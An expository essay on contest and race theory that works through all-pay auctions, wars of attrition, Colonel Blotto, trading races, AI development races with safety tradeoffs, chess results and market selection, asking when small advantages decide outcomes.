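Bargainers can split $10 in any proportion, but only one side can win an election, a patent or a monopoly licence. At best, equal rivals can each have an even chance of winning, and both usually spend something on the contest that they can't get back. A contest's decisiveness is how much a small lead in effort or capability raises the chance of winning.

### Decisiveness

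The ratio contest function puts a number on decisiveness. If A's effort is x and B's is y, A wins with probability

xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ).

The exponent r is the decisiveness. At r = 0 the contest is a coin toss, however hard either side tries. At higher values, A's chance of winning depends on its lead as follows:

| A's lead in effort | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 52.5% | 62% |
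| 5% | 51.2% | 62% | 92% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 72% | 99% |

For small leads, A's chance of winning depends roughly on the lead multiplied by r, so judging how much a lead matters requires knowing r. For example, a 5% lead at r = 10 gives A about the same chance as a 1% lead at r = 50.

Each side also chooses its effort, and tries harder if the prize is worth more to it. Suppose r = 1, A values the prize at 1 and B values it at 0.95. Each side raises its effort until a small further increase would add only as much to its expected winnings as the increase itself. For A this means y/(x + y)² = 1, and for B it means 0.95x/(x + y)² = 1, so B's effort is 95% of A's. A wins 51.3% of the time. After subtracting effort, A's expected gain is 0.263 and B's is 0.225. A small difference in what the prize is worth has a small effect on both the odds and the gains.

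A difference in valuation can also represent a difference in ability. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that a player who needs more effort to achieve the same result behaves exactly like one who values the prize less. If B needs 5% more effort than A, it competes as if the prize were worth about 5% less.

### When the highest effort always wins

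As r grows without limit, the slightest lead wins for certain. The contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder gets the prize and all bidders pay what they bid. Economists use it to model lobbying, research races, political campaigns and competition for promotion.

As in matching pennies, a predictable player loses. If A always bid 0.60, B could win every time by bidding 0.61. Both therefore have to randomise, and with valuations of 1 and 0.95 there is only one equilibrium. A picks its bid uniformly at random between 0 and 0.95. B bids zero 5% of the time and otherwise picks its bid the same way A does. When B bids more than zero, each side is equally likely to win, so overall B wins 47.5% of the time and A wins 52.5%.

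A wins only slightly more often than B but gets the whole expected surplus, which is the prize's value to the winner minus both bids. If A bids b, it wins with probability 0.05 + b. The prize is worth 1 to A, so its expected gain is 0.05 + b − b = 0.05, whatever it bids. If B bids b, it wins with probability b/0.95. The prize is worth 0.95 to B, so its expected winnings are b, the same as its bid, and its expected gain is 0.

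A gets 0.05 because it could always win by bidding just over 0.95, more than B would ever bid. B has no such guarantee, because A would be willing to outbid it.

This result gives only limited support to the small-difference claim. A gets the entire surplus however slight its advantage, but the surplus is never larger than that advantage. If B's valuation were 0.999, A would expect only 0.001. In bargaining with fixed costs, by contrast, a one-cent advantage could bring A the whole $10. With the original valuations, A would prefer a less decisive contest, because at r = 1 it expects 0.263, a smaller share of a much larger surplus.

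Two equal bidders each win half the time and expect to gain nothing, because their bids add up on average to the full value of the prize. If they agreed to toss a coin for it instead of bidding, each would gain half its value on average.

A difference of 0.01 in valuation can keep a third bidder out of the contest. Baye and colleagues report that when bidder A values the prize at 1 and the other two value it at 0.95 and 0.94, the bidder with the lowest valuation always bids zero. If the other two both value the prize at 0.95, there are many equilibria. In some, both compete with A, and in others only one does, but A's expected payoff is 0.05 in all of them.

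### Waiting for the other side to quit

The war of attrition is the standard model of a deadlock that harms both sides. Each side takes losses for as long as it holds out, and the prize goes to whoever holds out longer. Applications include strikes, firms staying in a declining industry, and companies promoting rival technical standards (Myatt 2005, *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*).

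Suppose two rivals, A and B, each value the prize at 1 and lose 1 per unit of time they wait. In the equilibrium the biologist John Maynard Smith described in 1974, each quits at random at a constant rate. That rate must make the other side indifferent between quitting and waiting a moment longer. If B quits at rate h, A loses t by waiting for a short time t and wins the prize with probability ht. The loss equals the expected gain when h = 1, and the same reasoning gives a rate of 1 for A.

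If both sides quit at rate 1, the war lasts half a unit of time on average. Each side spends an average of 0.5, so their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Nalebuff and Riley note in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (1985) that a contestant would do just as well by never competing.

If B values the prize at only 0.95, B must still quit at rate 1 to keep A indifferent. But A must now quit at rate 1/0.95, or 1.053, because B needs a better chance of winning to make waiting worthwhile. A therefore quits sooner on average, and B wins 1.053/2.053 of the time, or 51.3%. Both still expect to gain nothing, but B wins slightly more often despite valuing the prize less, because each side's quitting rate depends on the rival's valuation instead of its own.

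Many theorists distrust this result. Myatt calls the equilibrium "quirky" and cites Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989), who suggested that the weaker player should concede immediately. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, found that players never randomise in equilibrium if the payoffs from staying in vary at random and the two sides get different payoffs from quitting, however small the variation and the difference.

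The original game also has equilibria in which one side quits at once because it expects the other never to quit. The side that stays then wins without having to carry out its threat to wait. That side can be the weaker one, so these equilibria don't show that the stronger side wins.

### When the weaker side gives up at once

Adding a small chance that a player will never quit favours the stronger player. Suppose this chance is ε for each player, and A and B still value the prize at 1 and 0.95.

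After the start, the sides must still quit at the same rates as before, 1.053 for A and 1 for B. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. Once a side is sure that its rival is stubborn, it has no reason to wait, so all the players who will ever quit must have done so by the same moment on both sides. A quits faster, so it would reach this point first unless B sometimes gave up at the very start. The probability that B does so is 1 − ε⁰·⁰⁵, where ε is the share of players who are stubborn. This is 21% if one player in a hundred is stubborn and 50% if one in a million is. To reach 95%, ε would have to be about 10⁻²⁶.

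Quitting faster hurts A in the original equilibrium, but here it helps, because A gains a reputation for stubbornness more quickly if it stays. At ε = 1%, A wins about 59% of the time and has an expected gain of 0.21, while B's is zero. A 5% difference in valuation matters a good deal in this version, but stubborn players must be extremely rare before B almost always gives up at once.

Nalebuff and Riley drop the assumption, made so far, that both sides know which of them values the prize more. In their model, each side knows only its own valuation and the distribution that its rival's is drawn from. They found a continuous range of equilibria, in some of which one side is very aggressive and the other very passive, even if the two distributions are identical. A visible difference with no bearing on strength, such as a bird's colour, could decide which side is aggressive.

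An example in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that equally strong rivals can have unequal odds of winning. Suppose both valuations come from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so higher valuations are steadily rarer. For any positive number γ, there is an equilibrium in which A waits γv²/2 and B waits v²/(2γ), where v is each rival's own valuation. If γ = 1, they behave alike. If γ = ⅓, B waits nine times as long as A would with the same valuation, and B wins 75% of the time. Nalebuff and Riley sketch a way to restore even odds. If some animals never yield, the equilibrium is unique, and rivals with identical distributions behave identically.

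Myatt asked what happens when the distributions differ, so that one side looks stronger before the contest begins. He made the equilibrium unique with any one of three changes to the rules:

- Each side has a small chance of being unable to quit.
- The winner pays for part of the extra time it had planned to wait.
- The contest has a deadline, after which a random draw awards the prize.

As any of these changes becomes vanishingly small, the side that looks weaker almost always quits at once, even if it values the prize more. A side looks stronger if it is far more likely to have a very high valuation, because only a player who values the prize that much would carry out a threat to fight for a very long time. Uncertainty about a player's valuation can therefore help that player. If the valuations follow bell curves, the player with the wider curve looks stronger even if its average valuation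 is lower.

*The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) concludes that small asymmetries in perceived strength have a large effect. Myatt's 2005 examples suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on how small the change to the rules is. In one, A's and B's valuations are exponentially distributed, with averages of 1 and ⅔. The rule change is a deadline of 10, by which time each side would have spent ten times A's average valuation. If B has its median valuation, it values the prize more than A does 37% of the time but wins only 15% of the time.

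The same example can be solved for more evenly matched players. Let u be the valuation above which a player fights to the deadline, and k be A's average valuation divided by B's. An A with valuation v quits at the same moment as a B with valuation w if v/u = (w/u)ᵏ. For a B with its median valuation, this gives:

| | B values the prize more | B wins, deadline of 10 | B wins, deadline of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
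| **A's average is 50% higher** | 37% | 15% | 3% |
| **A's average is 5% higher** | 48% | 45% | 40% |

When A's average is only 5% higher, B loses little by looking weaker. B's chance of winning would fall to 5% only if the deadline were over 10⁴³. Myatt notes that players who are nearly alike fight unless the change to the rules is extremely small. His result is therefore good evidence that a large perceived difference can end a deadlock quickly, but it holds for nearly equal rivals only in extreme conditions.

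### Contests on several fronts

A small advantage can have only a small effect on the overall result, even if the slightest lead decides each fight. In the game of Colonel Blotto, two commanders each divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other's plan. Whoever sends more troops to a field wins it, and each commander wants to win as many fields as possible.

Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces in *The Colonel Blotto game* (2006). If the forces are 1 and 0.95 and there are at least three fields of equal value, the stronger commander wins 52.5% of the fields on average.

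With ten fields, the stronger commander can send each field a random force drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2. A rival force of z, up to 0.2, then wins a field with probability 5z. The weaker commander has a total force of 0.95, so it wins 4.75 fields on average however it divides its troops. It can hold the stronger commander to an average of 5.25 fields by leaving each field empty 5% of the time and otherwise drawing from the same range. It is hard to choose ten random forces that each follow these rules and also add up to exactly the available force, but Roberson proved that it is possible.

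The odds on each field are the same as in the all-pay auction with valuations of 1 and 0.95. But the gains are very different, because troops are free and have no other use. The weaker commander keeps the 47.5% of the fields it wins, while the weaker bidder spends as much on bids, on average, as it wins.

Being unpredictable protects the weaker commander, because a stronger commander who knew the weaker one's plan could put slightly more troops on every field and win all ten. The result also depends on scoring commanders by the number of fields they win. It would be a different game if a single prize went to whoever won the most fields.

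### Races between trading firms

On stock exchanges, a tiny lead decides some contests between trading firms. When new information makes a quoted price out of date, some firms rush to trade at the old price, while the firm that posted it rushes to cancel the quote. The exchange processes messages in the order they arrive, so a firm whose message arrives slightly late usually does no better than if it had sent none.

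Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using London Stock Exchange message records from 43 trading days in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, these records included failed attempts to trade, so the researchers could identify the losers. Races occurred about once a minute for each of the large companies in the FTSE 100 index and most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change), but races made up about a fifth of trading volume.

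Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses. They took part in most of the races and often lost to each other, so their share of the wins doesn't show that slightly faster firms take almost everything. A few microseconds decided who won a particular race, but no firm was ahead every time.

The concentration may reflect a large difference between these six firms and everyone else, since competing at these speeds requires specialised equipment and software. It is weak evidence about the effect of small differences among the six. The study also measured the value of the races but not the firms' spending on speed, so it doesn't test the all-pay auction's prediction that equal rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth.

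### Decisiveness and risk in AI races

Rivals may compete by taking risks as well as by spending money. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race between states to implement a powerful military technology, such as advanced AI, that could cause a disaster affecting all of them.

Each side chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus s. If a side wins, its technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each side values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival at 1 − E, where E measures enmity. At E = 0, a side doesn't mind which of them wins safely, and at E = 1, a safe win by its rival is as bad as a disaster.

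A side whose performance is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness. This formula uses the difference between the two sides' performances instead of their ratio, but small leads have a similar effect in both cases. A side with a lead of 0.05 wins 51% of the time at m = 1, 62% at m = 10 and 92% at m = 50.

Suppose the two sides are equally capable and know it. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount c, its chance of winning rises by mc/4. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − E)s = Es, so the benefit is mcEs/4. The cost is c/2, because the side wins half the time and its technology is then less safe. The two are equal when

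s = 2/(mE),

or both sides choose full safety if this is more than 1. With E = 0.9, neither side cuts any corners at m = 2. The chance of disaster is 56% at m = 5, 78% at m = 10 and 96% at m = 50.

Each side still wins half the time at every level of decisiveness, because both give up the same amount of safety. The equality claim is right about each side's odds of winning this race, but even odds don't prevent the disaster.

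A known lead can make the race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the case where m is infinite, so the side with the better performance always wins. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival gets (1 − E)s by losing, so the rival won't lower its own safety below that level to win. The leader can therefore stay ahead by giving up just enough safety that its rival would have to go below that level to beat it. If its lead in capability is D, this means s = D/E, up to a maximum of 1. The leader wins in every case, but it takes much more risk when its lead is narrow. With E = 0.9, the chance of disaster is 94% for a lead of 0.05, 50% for a lead of 0.45, and zero for a lead of 0.9 or more.

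Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They expect an AI race to be more decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if nobody knows which algorithms will work. Revealing each side's capability can raise or lower the risk, because rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart but cut more corners when they learn that they are close. In their model, revealing capabilities raises the overall risk only when the race is highly decisive.

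## Small edges over many rounds

A 51% chance of winning hardly matters in one round of matching pennies, but over a long series it can decide who finishes ahead or who goes broke. Suppose neither player gets better or worse with practice, so Even wins each round with probability 51%.

### How a lead grows

Even's average lead over Odd is 2 rounds after 100 rounds and 200 after 10,000. The effect of luck grows more slowly. The standard deviation of the lead, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is close to the square root of the number of rounds, or about 10 after 100 rounds and about 100 after 10,000. The average lead grows from about a fifth of a standard deviation to about two standard deviations.

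Using a bell curve, which approximates the lead well here, Even's chance of being ahead is about 58% after 100 rounds and 98% after 10,000. The 58% counts a tie as half, since after 100 rounds Even is ahead 54% of the time, level 8% and behind 38%.

Chess players measure an edge over a rival as a difference in Elo rating. A player rated D points above a rival has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. According to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a 400-point lead makes a player ten times more likely to win than the rival, which follows from the formula if there are no draws. A 51% chance of winning corresponds to a 7-point lead.

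| Chance of winning a round | Elo lead | Chance of being ahead after 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | Rounds needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 0.7 | 51% | 58% | about 680,000 |
| 51% | 7 | 58% | 98% | about 6,800 |
| 55% | 35 | 84% | over 99.9% | about 270 |
| 60% | 70 | 98% | over 99.9% | about 65 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of rounds needed to make the stronger agent just as likely to finish ahead. Any constant edge is enough to put that agent ahead eventually if the series never ends, but an edge of one round in a thousand would make almost no difference to most real rivalries.

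*Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates the effect of repetition with chess. Gwern Branwen compares Komodo, which he takes to be the top program of 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings were 3358 and 2882, which gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 a game. Branwen concludes that Komodo would win about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches. Komodo loses a match only if it loses at least three games, which has a probability of

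10 × 0.06³ × 0.94² + 5 × 0.06⁴ × 0.94 + 0.06⁵ ≈ 0.002.

This is correct if every game has a winner. But an expected score of 0.94 could also come from winning 88% of games and drawing 12%. Komodo would then never lose a game, and it would fail to win the match only if all five games were drawn, about once in 40,000 matches. Ignoring draws therefore overstates how many games Komodo would win and understates its chance of winning the match.

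The example is also weak evidence about small differences, because 476 Elo points is a huge gap. A player with a 51% chance of winning each game has only a 51.9% chance of winning a five-game match.

### Playing until one side is broke

A player can finish ahead without winning all of the opponent's money. In the gambler's ruin problem, each player starts with a reserve, the loser of each round pays the winner one unit, and play continues until one player has all the money.

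Let h(i) be Even's chance of ending with everything when it holds i units. After the next round Even will hold either i + 1 or i − 1, so

h(i) = 0.51 h(i + 1) + 0.49 h(i − 1).

Rearranging this gives

h(i + 1) − h(i) = (49/51) × [h(i) − h(i − 1)].

Each extra unit therefore adds 49/51 as much to Even's chance as the unit before it. The chance is 0 when Even has nothing and 1 when it has everything. If both players start with N units, adding up the steps gives Even a chance of

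1/(1 + (49/51)ᴺ).

This is 60% when each player starts with 10 units and 98% when each starts with 100.

The size of the stakes matters for the same reason. Suppose each player has $100. If they bet it all on one round, Even takes everything 51% of the time. Even's chance rises to 60% at $10 a round and 98% at $1 a round. Stakes that are small relative to reserves favour the better player because the players play more rounds before one of them goes broke, about 100 on average with $10 stakes and 4,800 with $1 stakes. The weaker player should therefore prefer a few large bets.

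A player with an edge can still lose if its reserve is small. If Even has 10 units and Odd has 100, Even goes broke two-thirds of the time despite being the better player. If Even has 100 units and Odd has 1,000, Even wins all of Odd's units 98% of the time. Odd has ten times Even's reserve in both cases, but with 100 units Even can survive a much longer run of bad luck. Against a rival with unlimited money, a player who wins 51% of rounds and starts with 17 units has about a 50% chance of never going broke.

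### Forecasters who bet against each other

Players can also stake a share of their wealth instead of a fixed amount, so their gains and losses compound. Economists study this as market selection, the idea that markets move wealth towards the traders with the most accurate beliefs. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) works through a simple case that resembles a betting pool.

In each round, either A or B happens, and the true probability of A is 0.60. One trader believes it is 0.60 and the other believes it is 0.58. Each puts $100 into the pool and divides it between A and B in proportion to its beliefs. (This split is best for a trader with logarithmic utility, who cares equally about every 1% change in wealth.) The accurate trader puts $60 on A and $40 on B, and the other puts $58 on A and $42 on B.

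The two traders split the $200 in proportion to how much each bet on the outcome that happens. If A happens, the accurate trader gets 200 × 60/118, or $101.69, and its rival gets $98.31. If B happens, the accurate trader gets $97.56 and its rival gets $102.44. The accurate trader loses more when B happens than it gains when A happens, but A happens more often.

Each time A happens, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to its rival's rises by a factor of 60/58. Each time B happens, it changes by a factor of 40/42. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

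0.6 ln(60/58) + 0.4 ln(40/42) ≈ 0.000825

per bet. If the traders start with equal wealth, the typical ratio is e^(0.000825n) after n bets, which is about 2.3 after 1,000 bets and 3,800 after 10,000.

Luck still matters for a long time. The less accurate trader is richer about a quarter of the time after 1,000 bets and 2% of the time after 10,000. A player who wins 49% of the rounds in matching pennies has almost the same chances of being ahead. But after 10,000 bets the less accurate trader typically has about 0.03% of the pool's wealth, while the weaker player in the sponsored version of matching pennies still gets about 49% of the money.

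This happens even though neither trader's forecasts improve as it gets richer. An edge that grows through winning would build up faster.

Compounding can still be slow. Branwen says an investing edge of 1% a year is worth a billionaire's fortune. If two investors start with the same amount, the one who earns 1% more each year is only about 1.6 times as rich after 50 years.

Equally accurate traders can end up with unequal wealth. If they have the same beliefs and save the same share of their wealth, they make the same bets, and the ratio between their wealth never changes. But traders can be equally accurate with different beliefs. When the true probability is 0.60, a trader who believes 0.58 does as well on average as one who believes just under 0.62. Neither has an edge, so the logarithm of their wealth ratio moves up and down at random. After 10,000 bets, there is a 57% chance that one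 of them is more than 100 times as rich as the other. Blume and Easley show that, if the betting never ends, each trader repeatedly goes from having nearly all the wealth to having nearly none.

### Different saving rates and missing bets

An accurate forecaster can still go broke by betting badly. If it knows that A has a 60% chance and puts everything on A, it loses everything the first time B happens. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, cites Blume and Easley's earlier result that, among traders who save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their next outcome eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the most accurate forecasters don't always end up richest. Sandroni found that they do if traders choose how much to save and all have the same discount factor.

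Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, allow discount factors to differ. If no trader could be better off without making another worse off, only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives in the long run. In the simple case with fixed beliefs, *The Market Organism* combines them in a survival index,

ln β − I,

where β is the trader's discount factor and I measures how far its beliefs are from the truth. I is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.000825 for the trader who believes 0.58. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses its whole share of the wealth.

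In the betting pool, a trader's discount factor is also the share of its wealth that it saves each round. If the accurate trader saves 95.0% and its rival saves 95.1%, the rival has the higher index and eventually gets all the wealth, though it needs about 86,000 bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead. But real savers differ by far more than a tenth of a percentage point, so a small difference in forecasting could easily matter less than a difference in saving.

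These results also require a complete market, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome. *The Market Organism* describes an incomplete market where an overly optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate. In a complete market, better-informed traders could profit by betting against the optimist's mistakes, but here some of those bets aren't available.

The theory is less settled for traders who learn. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems about when a trader's share of the wealth shrinks to zero. That theorem covers learning and different discount factors. The betting pool calculations don't depend on it, because both traders' beliefs are fixed.

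### When the edge fades or the rounds are linked

All these calculations assume that the edge persists. Suppose Even has a 51% chance of winning each of the first 1,000 rounds by exploiting a habit of Odd's, and then Odd breaks the habit. Even's average lead is then 20 rounds and stops growing, but luck keeps moving the actual lead up and down. By round 10,000, Even's chance of being ahead is 58%, compared with 98% if the edge had lasted.

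An edge between two programs can fade or reverse because developers keep improving the programs. In 2020, the chess program Leela Chess Zero beat its rival Stockfish by 106 points to 94 in a Chess.com championship (Doggers, *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*). Only 26 of the 200 games had a winner, so Leela must have won 19 and lost 7. A split that uneven would be unusual between equals. Yet Stockfish beat Leela by 23 wins to 16 in another competition that summer and has won every season of that competition since. The two events may have used different hardware and openings, so the results don't prove that the edge reversed.

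The rounds must also be independent. Two deterministic programs that start from the same position with the same inputs will play the same game every time, so 10,000 games would contain no more information than one.

Weaker links between rounds can matter too. Suppose Even has a 51% chance of winning a round on average, but the chance depends on conditions that stay the same throughout a series, such as the hardware. If this chance varies between series with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it will be above 50% in only 58% of series. Playing more rounds under the same conditions can't raise Even's chance of finishing ahead much above 58%. To finish ahead more reliably, Even would have to play many series under different conditions and combine the results.

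### Leaving and copying

In the gambler's ruin, the players can't stop until one of them has everything. A weaker player that can stop early may limit its losses or leave with a profit. Suppose Odd starts with 100 units, wins 49% of rounds and plans to leave as soon as it is 10 units ahead. If Even can cover those 10 units, Odd succeeds two-thirds of the time, so Even is no longer likely to take everything despite its edge. Odd still loses about 27 units on average, because it loses all 100 the other third of the time.

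A rival can also reduce its disadvantage by copying. In the betting pool, the price of a ticket that pays $1 if A happens is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. The price is 59 cents when both have the same wealth, and it approaches 60 cents as the accurate trader gets richer. A rival can learn from the price without knowing how the accurate trader makes its forecasts. If it moves its belief from 0.58 to 0.59, it halves its error and reduces its average loss per bet to a quarter. The typical wealth ratio after 10,000 bets is then about 8 instead of 3,800.

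Learning from prices can help the accurate trader too. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* finds that when traders naively learn from market prices, those prices become more accurate than the most accurate trader.

### When a better player can't win

A player can be consistently better without ever winning. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the right moves can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess is much harder, but a small advantage on the board is often not enough to force checkmate. If every game in a series is drawn, the better player never takes the lead, however long the series is.

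Human championship chess became less decisive as the players improved. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games had a winner when Wilhelm Steinitz beat Johannes Zukertort for the first world title in 1886. In Carlsen's five title matches, fewer than 25% of the slow games did. The article attributes the change to players making far fewer mistakes.

Correspondence chess has moved further toward draws. Players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use chess programs. In the 32nd world championship final, which ended in 2022, 119 of the 136 games were draws, according to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without his games, 116 of 120 were draws.

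Jon Edwards won that final on a tie-break with two wins and fourteen draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that one of his wins came from a clerical error. By contrast, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards checked his own old games with modern programs and found serious errors in almost all of them.

The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov. The ten players who got those wins shared the title. The other six had drawn with Dronov, and so missed the title because of an event unrelated to chess ability. In the 34th final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, and all were draws, according to Tani (2026), in *Report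 of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The final share of draws may be lower, because games with a winner could take longer to finish.

These draws could occur even if one player is better at choosing openings or using the programs, because the advantage may be too small to win a game. The players may also be close in ability because they all have access to similar programs and databases, which is a form of copying. The results are consistent with both explanations.

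When wins are rare, the better player needs a much longer series to reliably come out ahead. Suppose 98% of games are draws and the better player wins 60% of the rest. After 16 games, the number each player played in the 32nd and 33rd finals, the two would be level 74% of the time. The better player would be ahead 16% of the time and behind 10%. The better player would need about 3,400 games to have a 95% chance of being ahead, compared with 65 if there were no draws. If both players are good enough never to lose, they will stay level however many games they play.

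Matches between chess programs show that draws can hide a real difference. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a "Superfinal", usually of 100 games. The table shows some of Stockfish's results, taken from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*:

| Superfinal | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
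| Season 14 (2018–19) | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| Season 19 (2020) | Leela Chess Zero | 18 | 73 | 9 |
| Season 23 (2022) | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| Season 26 (2024) | Leela Chess Zero | 31 | 52 | 17 |
| Season 28 (2025) | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| Season 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

The share of draws fell by more than half, even though the programs were getting stronger, which should have produced more draws. The most likely reason is the choice of openings. A report published by the African Chess Confederation explains that the best programs had become so good that organisers needed heavily lopsided openings to separate them. Each opening gives one side a comfortable advantage, and the two programs take turns playing that side.

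A game from a balanced opening usually ends in a draw even when one program plays slightly better. But that small difference can decide the game when the opening position is close to the line between a draw and a win. The stronger program can then win with the favoured side and hold a draw with the other.

An opening can also be too lopsided. If the favoured side always wins, each program wins one game of the pair, and the result doesn't show which program is stronger. Stefan Pohl, who publishes sets of unbalanced openings for testing chess programs, recommends switching to less lopsided ones if fewer than 45% of games are draws. He expects stronger programs and faster hardware to produce more draws, which would require more lopsided openings. Fewer than 45% of games were drawn in each of the 2025 and 2026 Superfinals, so many of the wins may have cancelled out.

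Factors other than a program's ability can also decide these games. According to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), Leela lost one game in a drawn position because it ran out of time, probably due to a bug.

Stockfish has won twelve TCEC seasons in a row, but its victory in 2026 was only 59 points to 41. That is a lead of about 63 Elo points on openings selected to produce winners, and the lead would probably be smaller on balanced openings. The title goes to whoever scores more points over the match, so a small difference can decide it, as one extra win in 100 games did in Season 14.

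Correspondence players are testing another way to separate rivals who nearly always draw. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a tournament that began in November 2025 with a tie-break system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side finishes with more material scores 3–1, and an equal draw scores 2–2. A player whose advantage is too small to win a single game can therefore still win a tournament.

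## When winning adds to capability

In most of the contests discussed so far, winning brings money, territory or a prize but doesn't make the winner better at the next round. With feedback, winning can also make the winner more capable, so a player who gets ahead of an equal rival by luck can become the stronger of the two.

### Hibbard's experiments

Hibbard ran software experiments to test whether computing resources also decide contests between programs much smaller than those in his proof. The predictor and the evader each used a lookup table to learn the other's behaviour. Such a table might list what the rival did after each recent pattern of moves, so a larger table can hold more patterns. The tables normally started at the same size, and after each round the winner's table grew and the loser's shrank. Over a broad range of settings, one program eventually got all the resources and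 kept them.

This result occurs even when the programs start with tables of equal size, because luck eventually gives one of them a slightly larger table. That program then predicts a little better, wins more often and gets a larger table still, so the contest doesn't end in a draw.

Hibbard also added occasional random moves so that repeated runs wouldn't all turn out the same way. When he made these moves more frequent, neither program could keep all the resources.

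A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose two players share 100 units, and each round moves one unit from the loser to the winner. The player with more units wins 60% of the rounds in which both rely on their tables, but a coin toss decides some of the rounds instead. The last column shows how long a player who has all 100 units takes, on average, to fall back to 50:

| Rounds decided by a coin toss | Rounds won by the player with more units | Average number of rounds to fall back to 50 |
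|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | about 9.6 billion |
| Half | 55% | about 1.25 million |
| Nine in ten | 51% | about 5,600 |
| All | 50% | 2,550 |

Even when a coin decides every round, one player will sometimes hold all 100 units, but it soon loses some of them. The game is stable in the sense that no lead is permanent, but the split does not stay equal. Random moves prevent a permanent lead because a simple lookup table can't predict them, though Hibbard warns that more sophisticated algorithms could learn to predict a pseudo-random generator.

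The experiments are limited as evidence about real rivals. Hibbard reports the results in words and doesn't say how quickly one side took over or how many random moves it took to prevent this. He also built the feedback into the rules, so the experiments show what happens if winning adds to capability, not how often it does. His programs can't leave the game, copy each other or form alliances. Hibbard suggests that the same arms race is a reasonable explanation for the growth in income inequality since the start of the information economy, but the experiments don't test this.

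### How fast the leader grows

Feedback doesn't require a contest. Capability may simply help an agent to build more capability, as when a company uses its own software to write better software. A simple model of this is

x′ = xᵃ,

where x is an agent's capability, x′ is the speed at which it grows, and a is the strength of the feedback. In percentage terms, the agent grows at a rate of xᵃ⁻¹. If a is above 1, the more capable agent has the higher percentage growth rate. If a is below 1, it has the lower one, and if a is exactly 1, the rates are equal.

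Suppose A starts at 1.05 and B at 1:

| a | Time | A | B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.3 | 36.0 | 1.008 |
| 1 | 10 | 23,128 | 22,026 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 420 | 20 | 21 |

At a = 0.5, A's relative lead almost disappears, but the difference between their capabilities grows from 0.05 to 0.30. B's chances therefore improve if the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the two capabilities, but get worse if they depend on the difference.

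At a = 2, A's advantage grows slowly for most of the period. A is 11% ahead of its rival at time 0.5 and 91% ahead at time 0.9, but 21 times as capable as its rival at time 0.95. In the equation, A's capability becomes infinite just afterwards, which is impossible, so real growth would have to slow down at some point. If it slowed at time 0.5, A would have gained very little from its head start.

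A smaller head start needs a longer period of accelerating growth to become a large lead. When A starts 5% ahead, the ratio reaches 21 once B has grown twentyfold. When A starts 0.1% ahead, B has to grow about 950-fold for the ratio to reach 21. A small difference produces a clear winner here only if a stays above 1 for long enough.

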